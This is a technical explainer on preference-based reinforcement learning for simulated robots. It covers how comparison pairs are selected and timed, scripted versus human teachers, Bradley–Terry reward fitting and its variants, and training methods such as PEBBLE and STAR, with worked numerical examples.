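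On some of the 2017 tasks, disagreement sampling gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the learner, as *APRIL* had tried to do. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), however, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random selection on a four-legged walking robot. Choosing pairs to be as varied as possible did no better than random and took longer to compute.

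*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why careful selection often barely beats random selection. Many newer algorithms draw clips from all of the robot's past behaviour, so the clips often show situations that the current policy rarely reaches. Answers about these clips may make the learned reward more accurate overall, but they do little to help the current policy improve. In the paper's demonstration, a point moved across a square towards a goal, and both random and disagreement sampling tended to pick clips from outside the area that the policy was visiting.

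One remedy was to choose pairs at random from the ten most recent episodes. On all six Control Suite tasks tested, the resulting method beat two disagreement-sampling methods that used the same number of comparisons. It also did well on three Meta-World tasks. Taking 20 or 50 per cent of the pairs from the full history made the results worse. Among other changes, the method also trained more on recent behaviour. Choosing recent pairs helped on its own, but the full gain depended on combining it with this extra training.

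A weakness of this approach is that a reward accurate only near the current behaviour needs more answers whenever the behaviour changes. On some tasks, the robot stopped improving after the questions stopped. The explanation also doesn't account for the poor results in 2017. Hu and colleagues point out that algorithms that train only on fresh behaviour, as the 2017 one did, already draw their pairs from the current policy.

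A third option is to compare new behaviour with old. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) paired clips recorded after the latest reward update with clips from before it, so that the teacher was, in effect, judging whether the robot was getting better. According to the main text, a third of the pairs were chosen this way, a third by random sampling and a third by disagreement sampling. However, the published settings list only random and disagreement sampling, at half each, so the experiments don't establish how much comparing new behaviour with old helped.

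Researchers have also considered how hard a pair is to answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists ease of answering alongside uncertainty, closeness to the current policy, variety and the effort of generating the question. *SPEAR* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the teacher, predicts which pairs the model will be able to answer and asks only about those. Some methods combine criteria. DUO, from *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), selects informative, varied pairs close to the current policy.

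### When to ask

Early comparisons are often the least useful. An untrained robot does almost everything badly, so its clips rarely contain a meaningful difference to judge, as *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out. *PEBBLE* (2021) addresses this by having the robot explore before the first comparison. But the learned reward still needs some initial comparisons to train on. In the 2017 Atari experiments, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came from an untrained policy.

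After that, the system asked questions less often as training went on, about half as often each time the training time doubled. More of the answers therefore came early, when the reward was poor, but some were left for behaviour that appeared later.

Asking all the questions at the start worked badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The exact schedule seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues asked the same total number of questions at a constant, falling or rising rate, and found no large difference on most tasks. In practice, the 2017 contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their answers on a narrow range of behaviour.

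### Scripted teachers

Lee and colleagues used scripted teachers in all their tests, as did Hu and colleagues. The basic scripted teacher always picks the clip with the higher total reward. It answers instantly, never gets tired and can detect differences too small for a person to see.

Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* to test learning from less perfect teachers. Their general formula for the probability that the teacher picks the first clip is

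$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R_1 - R_2)}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the hidden reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the teacher is, and $\gamma$ sets how much the earlier part of the clip counts. They changed one thing at a time:

| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
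| Noisy | Often picks wrongly when the totals are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Reverses one answer in ten | 10% error rate |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor | Both totals below a threshold |
| Tie-giving | Calls a tie if the clips are about equally good | Difference below a threshold |

The noisy teacher picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time when the totals differ by one point, and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by three. The short-sighted teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65 per cent of the weight. The threshold for skips and ties is a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip, so it rises as the robot improves. If the robot averages 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip is worth 20 points on average and the threshold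 is 2.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better results than perfect answers did. So allowing "tie" and "can't tell" can help the learner as well as the teacher, and is probably better than forcing a guess.

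The imperfect teachers are still much simpler than people. The mistaken teacher reverses answers at random, while a person who misreads the camera angle may keep making the same error. Collecting more answers will tend to average out random errors but not repeated ones.

### People compared with scripted teachers

In the 2017 robot experiments, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones, except on the Ant, where they were better. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and often gave results similar to those from 40 per cent fewer scripted answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, differences between contractors and the uneven pace of work may explain the gap.

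Yuan and colleagues found that how crowd labels compare with scripted labels can depend on the learning algorithm. They trained policies on nine sets of recordings from the Hopper, the Walker and the Half-Cheetah, and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. With one offline algorithm, IQL, policies averaged 73.3 with crowd labels and 73.7 with scripted labels. With another, TD3+BC, crowd labels did much worse, averaging 51.9 against 74.8. Changing the reward network to a transformer, which can account for the order of events, reversed that result, with 71.8 for crowd labels and 63.3 for scripted ones. With only three seeds per dataset, it would be unwise to generalize from any one of these comparisons.

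A more recent study, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used far fewer labels. Its method starts from ten answered pairs and estimates the answers to at least 10,000 more by matching their videos to the clips in those ten. Four people outside robotics provided the human labels for the Meta-World tasks, and those for the Hopper and Walker came from an earlier study. The table also includes a separate control from the same work, in which the policy trained with every reward set to zero. The first three rows are normalised returns and the next four are success rates in per cent.

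| Dataset | Zero reward | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

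The average with human labels is only about three points lower, and the two Walker datasets account for the whole difference. On the other five, policies trained on human labels scored very slightly higher on average. The medium-expert Walker result is worrying because the policy trained on human labels scored lower than the one trained on no reward at all. Scores varied by about seven points between runs, so this could be partly chance, but the human labels don't appear to have helped there.

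Scripted labels have failed too. Luu and colleagues used human labels for another Hopper dataset, even in their main experiments, because none of the methods had worked with scripted labels, even in large numbers.

People and scripts can give different answers and still produce similar scores. In the drone experiment by Merk and colleagues, the annotator had also written the reward for the manoeuvre, a loop. Excluding ties, the annotator's choices matched that reward on only 60.7 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random choices. Drones trained on the annotator's answers and drones trained on answers scripted from the reward could both perform the loop. A scripted teacher can therefore be a reasonable test of whether an algorithm learns, even if it is a poor model of what a person would choose.

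Because of the cost of using people, most preference research in robotics still relies on scripted teachers that judge by a hidden reward, apart from some qualitative demonstrations, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026). This especially affects the advice on choosing pairs. In *B-Pref*, the tie-giving teacher most often called pairs equal when they had the most uncertainty. A person may have to guess at such pairs, which a perfect scripted teacher can always separate.

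### How many answers, and what they cost

Contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per answer, so 5,000 answers took roughly five hours. At the US minimum wage, that cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. The simulated robots needed only 700 human answers, or under an hour of work at that pace, to perform nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward.

Other estimates are much higher. Wang and colleagues put the human time needed for preference learning at about 84 hours for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 seconds each. The annotator in Merk and colleagues' drone work needed 4 hours and 43 minutes to produce 1,000 usable labels, including time spent on training. The table shows how much the pace of answering matters.

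| Labels | Where researchers have used or needed about this many | Time at 4 seconds each | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50–100 | Recorded Hopper and Walker data | 3–7 minutes | 25–50 minutes |
| 1,000 | Recorded Meta-World data | 1.1 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 5,500 | Atari games in 2017 | 6.1 hours | 46 hours |
| 10,000–20,000 | Meta-World in *B-Pref* | 11–22 hours | 83–167 hours |

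The first two rows come from Luu and colleagues, who measured how many labels an ordinary offline method needed to match training on the task's own reward. Their own method often needed fewer, and only ten on the door task. These counts apply when the recordings already exist. A robot that is still learning in the simulator keeps producing new behaviour, and *B-Pref* allowed thousands of labels for the harder arm tasks.

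Repeating an experiment multiplies the labeling time, because each training run produces its own clips. Ten runs with 10,000 labels each would take a person about 110 hours at four seconds per answer, and comparing two methods would double that. A scripted teacher can provide the same number of labels with almost no human effort. But a researcher who wants only one good backflip needs labels for only one successful run, so using a person is practical.

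## Fitting a reward to the comparisons

The next job is to turn the comparisons into a reward function that can score every simulation step, including the large majority that nobody has watched. The usual method is to train a neural network using a choice model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From two totals to a probability

The learned reward, written $\hat r$, is a network that takes the robot's observations and torques at one step and outputs one number. For the robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, it had two layers of 64 units. The total for a clip is the sum of these numbers over its steps. A 1.5-second clip had between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the robot:

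$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose each clip with a probability proportional to $e^R$. The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so the probability of choosing the first clip is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{R_1}$ gives the second form, the logistic function, which depends only on the gap between the totals. If the totals are 2.0 and 1.2, the gap is 0.8 and $P$ is 0.69. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and a gap of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 139 Elo points.

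The fit uses the cross-entropy loss. If $\mu$ is 1 when the person picks the first clip, 0 when they pick the second and 0.5 for a tie, the loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\mu \ln P - (1-\mu)\ln(1-P)$$

In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the person picks the first clip, 1.17 if they pick the second and 0.77 if they call a tie. A network that gives the two clips in every pair equal totals has a loss of 0.69 whatever people answer, so a trained network's loss should be below 0.69.

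Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. When the person picks the first clip, widening the gap lowers the loss at a rate of $1 - P = 0.31$. Training therefore pushes the reward up at every step of the preferred clip and down at every step of the other, with this same strength throughout. If a Hopper takes off clumsily and then lands well, preferring that clip also raises the reward for the clumsy take-off. Only other comparisons, in which clumsy take-offs lose, can correct this.

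The plain formula also treats a mistake as nearly impossible when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random:

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

This allowance changes the 0.69 in the example to 0.67 and the loss from 0.37 to 0.40. The difference is much greater when the network is confident and the answer contradicts it. At a gap of 6, a contrary answer gives a loss of 6.0 under the plain formula, so one mistaken answer can outweigh many correct ones. With the allowance, the loss for any single answer can't exceed 3.0.

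### Scale, offset and strength

Comparisons can't determine the reward's offset. If both clips last 25 steps, adding 1 to the reward at every step makes the totals 27.0 and 26.2, but $P$ is still 0.69. Comparisons determine the scale only indirectly. Doubling every reward widens the gap to 1.6 and raises $P$ to 0.83, so the best-fitting scale depends on how consistently people answer. If one group prefers the first clip 69 per cent of the time and a more careful group prefers it 83 per cent of the time, the fitted gap between the clips is twice as large for the second group. The size of a learned reward therefore reflects both how much better a clip is and how reliable the teachers were.

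The best policy is the same at any reward scale, but the scale affects training. The algorithm's learning rate and its small bonus for keeping actions varied both suit rewards of a particular size. If a new fit doubled the rewards, the bonus would count for half as much relative to them. The 2017 system therefore shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots. For Atari it used a standard deviation of 0.05, so the researchers could keep the settings they used with the real reward.

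A single answer also doesn't show how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer this from response times, since people tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better. Some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks answers by speed only within a group, such as those from one person. Training then favours larger gaps in reward between the two options in pairs that were answered faster. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

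On artificial data with simulated response times, *ResponseRank* matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Its control tasks measured preference strength by simulated returns, so they don't show whether response times help with real teachers. People spend part of their response time watching the video clips, which would make the signal noisier.

### Several networks and held-out answers

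A network fitted to 700 answers can match nearly all of them and still be wrong about other clips. The 2017 system reduced this risk by averaging the rewards from the three networks it also used to choose pairs. It trained each network on a random sample as large as the full set of answers, with some answers repeated and others left out. The networks' rewards tend to be similar for behaviour that the answers cover well and to differ elsewhere. The system normalised each network's rewards first, because a network with outputs ten times as large would otherwise dominate the average.

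Sampling in this way misses about 37 per cent of the answers ($1/e$), and Christiano and colleagues also held out this share to test each network. They penalised large weights, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual answers, and adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. With a training loss of 0.40, for example, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. If it is higher, the network needs a stronger penalty, but if it is lower, the penalty may be preventing the network from learning what it could.

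### Capping the gap

Even with these precautions, the basic loss can make a network overconfident, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' totals grows. When the person picks the first clip, the loss is 0.37 at a gap of 0.8, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. If a network can separate all of its training pairs, further training just widens the gaps. Limiting the reward at each step doesn't solve this. The networks in *STAR*, a 2025 method, output values between −1 and 1, but the totals of two 50-step clips could still differ by 100.

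Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, change the label. For a pair in which the person picked the first clip, they replace the label of 1 with $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln P - \varepsilon \ln(1-P)$$

The slope of this loss, as the gap widens, is $P - (1-\varepsilon)$. It is zero when $P = 1-\varepsilon$, which happens at a gap of

$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

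For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2. The example pair, with its gap of 0.8, has a loss of 0.45. Training still widens that gap, but with a push of 0.21 instead of the plain loss's 0.31. Above 2.2, the push reverses and training narrows the gap. Some pairs can still have larger gaps, because the same network has to fit every pair. If clip A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, then A beats C by 4.4.

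The best value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with 100 comparisons benefited from more smoothing than tasks with 1,000 or 4,000, where overfitting is less severe. Even $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which puts the best gap at 4.6, helped noticeably, and removing the smoothing lowered the scores on all three tasks they tested. Too much smoothing biases the reward because it treats clear preferences as doubtful. The scripted teachers in these tests made no errors, so the gains came from preventing overconfidence, not from correcting mistaken labels.

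### Using disagreement in the prediction

Merk and colleagues use the disagreement between networks directly in the formula for $P$. Their method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), computes the mean and standard deviation of the networks' outputs at every step. The mean total for a clip, $m$, is the sum of the step means. The spread, $s$, is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. The probability of choosing the first clip is then

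$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which Wilson and colleagues had also used in 2012. Suppose the mean totals are again 2.0 and 1.2, and each clip has 25 steps. If the networks' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, each clip's spread is $\sqrt{25 \times 0.1^2} = 0.5$ and $P$ is 0.87. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the spread is 2 and $P$ is only 0.61.

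The table gives the loss for this pair under each formula, and for a pair with a gap of 6.

| Formula | Gap 0.8, person picks the first clip | Gap 6, person picks the first clip | Gap 6, person picks the second clip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.37 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| 10% random answers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| STAR, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| REC, spread 0.5 per clip | 0.14 | 0.00 | 39.1 |
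| REC, spread 2 per clip | 0.49 | 0.02 | 4.1 |

Only STAR's loss goes up when the network becomes too confident in a correct prediction. The allowance for random answers mainly protects against mistaken labels. REC penalizes a wrong prediction lightly when the networks disagree and very heavily when they agree. The spread between the networks is therefore important, but it has two problems.

First, the networks can lower their loss on pairs they already predict correctly by agreeing more closely. Merk and colleagues add a penalty, $(\bar\sigma - \sigma_{\text{target}})^2$, which keeps the average standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ near a chosen target $\sigma_{\text{target}}$. Before each new fit, they also test every network on the latest answers and restart the worst one from random weights.

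The other is that the formula for the spread assumes errors at different steps are independent. This is doubtful, because consecutive steps of a clip look very similar, so a network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a standard deviation of 0.1 per step would give a spread of 2.5 instead of 0.5, and $P$ would be 0.59 instead of 0.87.

REC has taught drones acrobatic manoeuvres, but a walking task from the Control Suite shows the effect of its loss more clearly. With 1,000 scripted comparisons, the ordinary loss led to a return of 719 and REC's loss to 778. An exploration bonus raised that to 829, and restarting the worst network lowered it slightly, to 815. Training on the real reward gave 931. The experiment used only three seeds, and the 778 has a standard deviation of 66, so the evidence that the new loss helps on its own is weak.

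### Whether people add up rewards

All of these formulas assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy could collect starting from state $s$. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

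$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

and the probability of choosing the first clip is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's.

For example, suppose a robot on a grid loses a point for every move until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it moving two squares towards the goal, and another shows it moving two squares away. Each clip's rewards add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot has made two moves and needs two more to return to where it started. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

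The two models can also predict opposite preferences between clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the car loses no reward. A second car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape, which loses it some reward. The first car therefore has a higher total reward than the second, but also higher regret.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They had first learned the rewards, expressed as dollars, and practised driving the van. On held-out answers, the regret model predicted people's choices better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted them well, since the regret model typically gave the answer people chose a probability of 57 per cent,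 and the summed-reward model 54 per cent.

The practical difference was also modest. With large sets of answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving, while with small sets the regret model did so more often. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, that model produced policies worse than random driving.

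Regret is also much harder to compute, because $V^*$ depends on the reward function and so changes whenever the fit does. On a small grid, a program can approximate it from a set of policies prepared in advance. For a Hopper, computing it exactly would mean solving the control problem again at each stage of the fit. The model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely when they don't know the task.

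*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program fits rewards as if they judged by summed reward. The fitted numbers then estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action. Treating advantage as reward isn't necessarily harmful when episodes have a fixed length. The best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have less, so a policy that maximises the total still chooses the best actions. When episodes vary in length, the robot can still be misled if the fitted numbers are all too high or too low by the same amount.

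### Rewards that depend on what came before

The standard learned reward takes only the current observations and action as input, so it can't count repeated movements. This makes a double backflip hard to reward, because a Hopper's current state doesn't record how many turns it has made since take-off.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the sum with

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

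where $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so they indicate which moments mattered most to the choice. In a maze with a four-legged robot, they rose sharply when the robot turned towards its goal or flipped over. The robot then trains on $\hat r_t$ alone, computed from its recent history.

Kim and colleagues used 300 human answers to teach a Hopper a double backflip, which it failed to learn with a memoryless reward. They also trained policies on recorded behaviour with human labels, with eight runs per dataset. Each row of the table gives an average over four datasets, as a success rate in per cent for the robot arm and as a normalised score otherwise. The LSTM is an older type of network with memory, used here without the weights $w_t$.

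| Task | Task's own reward | Memoryless reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The mazes provide the best evidence for the method. In the second row, most of the gain over the memoryless reward comes from one Hopper dataset, where the memoryless score varied widely between runs. Memory alone doesn't explain the results, since the LSTM also has memory and did worse than the memoryless reward on the robot arm. The weights may be responsible, or the transformer may be a better network for the task.

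On the Hopper and Walker, the memoryless and LSTM rewards did worse with human labels than with scripted ones, while the Preference Transformer did well with both. Scripted teachers compare summed rewards, so this result would make sense if people judge clips some other way. But the human labels came from the researchers, who know robotics well and may judge clips differently from contractors.

### Several criteria

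A single choice can also hide a conflict, for example when one clip is faster and the other is more careful. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed list of attributes, whereas Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name their own criteria and choose a winner on each. Their single network takes the words of the criterion as an input, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar. Its loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry losses for all the criteria.

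Suppose the first clip wins on speed, with a total of 2.0 against 1.2, and the second wins on care, also with 2.0 against 1.2. Each answer has a loss of 0.37, for a combined loss of 0.74, and training can reduce both losses. If both answers went into a single reward, they would contradict each other, and the lowest possible combined loss would be 1.39, reached when the clips have equal totals.

For a task in which a robot puts toast on a plate, people gave 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, or about five per pair, using 41 different labels for the criteria. Each answer took roughly half as long as an ordinary comparison because people watched a pair once and then judged it several times. Giving all the answers for a pair would still take longer than making one ordinary comparison.

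Across four tasks with real robots, the method scored 38 percentage points higher than the next best, with 20 trials per method on each task. The simulated results are mixed. When the robot had to put two objects into the right containers, the method succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for overall preferences with the same number of answers, a difference within the margin of error for three seeds. When the robot had to place a nut on a peg quickly, the method scored 1.19 against 0.73. The recordings showed fast placements only on the other peg, so the policy had to combine speed from one set of examples with the target from another.

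The reward is only partly responsible for these gains. Torne and colleagues also averaged the learned criteria into one number and used a different algorithm to train a policy on it, which succeeded on only 18 per cent of the container trials. Their own policy receives a separate target score for each criterion, which also lets a user change the robot's behaviour after training. But somebody has to choose those targets, and the list of criteria is fixed after training.

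### Signs of a bad fit

The most common warning sign is a held-out loss that rises while the training loss keeps falling. If the training loss drops from 0.50 to 0.20 and the held-out loss climbs from 0.55 to 0.80, the network is memorising answers, and its predictions for other clips are worse than guessing. A very low training loss can also be suspicious on its own. If people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of their answers on clear pairs are wrong, and no predictor can average a loss below 0.20 on new answers to such pairs.

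The network may still accurately predict held-out answers from earlier in training after the robot has started doing something new, because those answers concern the same old behaviour as the training answers. A better check is to predict each new batch of answers before training on it, as REC does to choose which network to restart. If the network gives the first clip a 0.69 probability of being chosen in each of 100 new pairs, people should choose it about 69 times. If they choose it only 50 times, the reward no longer matches their judgments of the current behaviour.

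The pairs for this check should be a random sample. A system that selects pairs on which its networks disagree will collect unusually hard ones, so its accuracy on them will look poor even if the fit is fine. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the reward is right. If every Hopper that lands well in the clips also jumps high, a reward for height alone will predict the answers almost perfectly.

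## Training the robot on the learned reward

Once the reward network can score every step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. These algorithms usually assume a fixed reward, but the learned reward changes whenever people answer more questions. Suppose the early clips show a Hopper flailing on the spot, and people prefer the ones in which it leans forward. The learned reward for leaning might then be 0.5 per step. Once the robot can hop, leaning often leads to a fall, and new answers lower that reward to −0.2. By then the policy has already learned to lean, and the program's records of leaning still list the old reward of 0.5.

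### Discarding old data or relabelling it

An on-policy algorithm runs the current policy, scores the behaviour with the current reward, updates the policy and then discards the data, so out-of-date records don't build up. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because these cope well with a changing reward. For the robots they used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They adjusted only one of its settings, the bonus for keeping actions varied. If that bonus is too small, the policy can stop trying alternatives before the reward has finished changing. PPO is a simpler algorithm of the same type.

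Discarding data is wasteful, because every update needs new simulation. An off-policy algorithm keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. One example is SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Leaving aside SAC's own bonus for varied actions, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

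$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the stored reward, $s'$ is the next state, $V(s')$ is the network's current estimate of the return from there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor such as 0.99. An out-of-date $r$ makes the target wrong, and the error then spreads to earlier steps through $V$. If every stored reward were too high by 0.7, as for leaning in the example, the estimates would end up too high by $0.7/(1-0.99) = 70$.

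But only $r$ goes out of date. The states and actions record what happened in the simulation, which new answers don't change. The program can therefore recompute every stored reward with the latest network and continue training. This relabelling takes some computing but no new simulation.

### The 2017 robot results

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used the on-policy approach on eight MuJoCo tasks, from a simple pendulum to the Ant. A quarter of the comparisons were of behavior from an untrained policy, and the rest were collected during training at a decreasing rate.

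With 700 human answers, the policies nearly matched TRPO trained on the real reward. With 1,400 scripted answers, they slightly outperformed it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, meaning that it gives more useful credit along the way, because a fitted reward tends to be positive for any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. They give a similar explanation for the Ant, which learned more from human answers than from scripted ones. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score.

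The evidence for human answers is weaker than for scripted ones. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five runs. Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the real one, so a second run with human answers could have gone differently. For two of the tasks, one of the researchers answered the questions.

### PEBBLE step by step

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel combined off-policy training with relabelling in *PEBBLE*. On the Control Suite, their method works as follows:

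1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, before anyone answers a question.
2. A program shows the teacher a batch of paired clips, each 50 steps long. It picks the pairs for which the predicted choice is closest to 50–50.
3. Three reward networks train on all the answers so far.
4. The program relabels the whole replay buffer, including the steps from the exploration phase.
5. SAC trains the policy while the robot takes another 20,000 steps. The process then returns to step 2 until the questions run out.

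During exploration, the reward depends only on how unfamiliar a state is:

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. The reward is 0.69 if that state is 2 units away and −2.3 if it is 0.1 units away. Maximising this reward roughly maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely and evenly the robot spreads its time among them. The teacher's first clips then show a range of movements instead of random twitching.

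The researchers tested the method ten times each on a running Cheetah, a Walker and a four-legged robot. With 1,400 scripted answers, it matched SAC trained on the real reward. For comparison, they rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and gave it up to 2,100 answers, but it fell short of PPO trained on the real reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling greatly improved the results, and exploring first improved them further. Exploring first also helped the PPO version on two of the three robots.

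The method also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but some of these needed far more comparisons. The budget was 25,000 comparisons for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. At four seconds per comparison, 50,000 would take a person about 56 hours.

The researchers acted as the teachers for a few behaviours that had no programmed reward. For example, they taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 answers. They also found that a Walker trained on the Control Suite's own reward could get the maximum score while walking on one leg. They used another 200 answers to teach it to walk on both, an improvement that the benchmark's score would not have revealed.

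### Why the questions have to continue

All these methods keep collecting feedback as the robot improves. As a policy learns, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't show, so a reward fitted only to those clips captures only part of the goal.

Christiano and colleagues got endless Pong rallies when they gathered all the human comparisons at the start. An untrained player misses most balls, so its clips probably teach the reward network that missing is bad, but contain few winning shots for people to prefer. A policy that returns every ball then does very well under the learned reward. Under the game's own score, an endless rally earns zero, which is better than losing but much worse than winning. More training on the same reward wouldn't help, because the policy is already maximising it, so someone has to compare the rally with a winning shot.

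New answers also need enough influence to change the reward. In the Atari experiments, the reward network trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that the many older answers didn't outweigh the new ones. Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Q-function, which also needs to be accurate for the situations the current policy reaches.

### Overestimated values and STAR

Even if the questions continue during training, an off-policy algorithm can overestimate how well the robot will do. Suppose three actions are all worth 10, but the Q-function estimates them at 9, 10 and 12. The policy picks the action estimated at 12, and that error enters the targets for earlier steps. Mistakes in the learned reward make the problem worse, especially when there are few answers.

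Bai and colleagues designed STAR for this situation. Besides capping the reward gap between clips, it trains a second, more cautious Q-function using only actions from the replay buffer. This function estimates the value of a state as

$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{Q/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over recorded actions. A very large $\beta$ gives their ordinary average, and a very small one gives the highest value among them. For two equally common actions worth 1 and 3, $\beta = 1$ gives 2.4. An action that the robot has never tried can't raise the estimate, however high the main Q-function rates it. A penalty then keeps the policy close to the actions that the cautious function favours.

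Bai and colleagues tested STAR on three Control Suite tasks and three Meta-World tasks, with five runs each and between 100 and 4,000 scripted answers. They divided each score by that of SAC trained on the real reward. STAR averaged 0.94, compared with 0.70 for MRN, the best earlier method in the test, and 0.53 for PEBBLE. PEBBLE had matched SAC on the running Cheetah with 1,400 answers, but Bai and colleagues allowed only 100 for that task. So STAR's main advantage is that it needs fewer answers.

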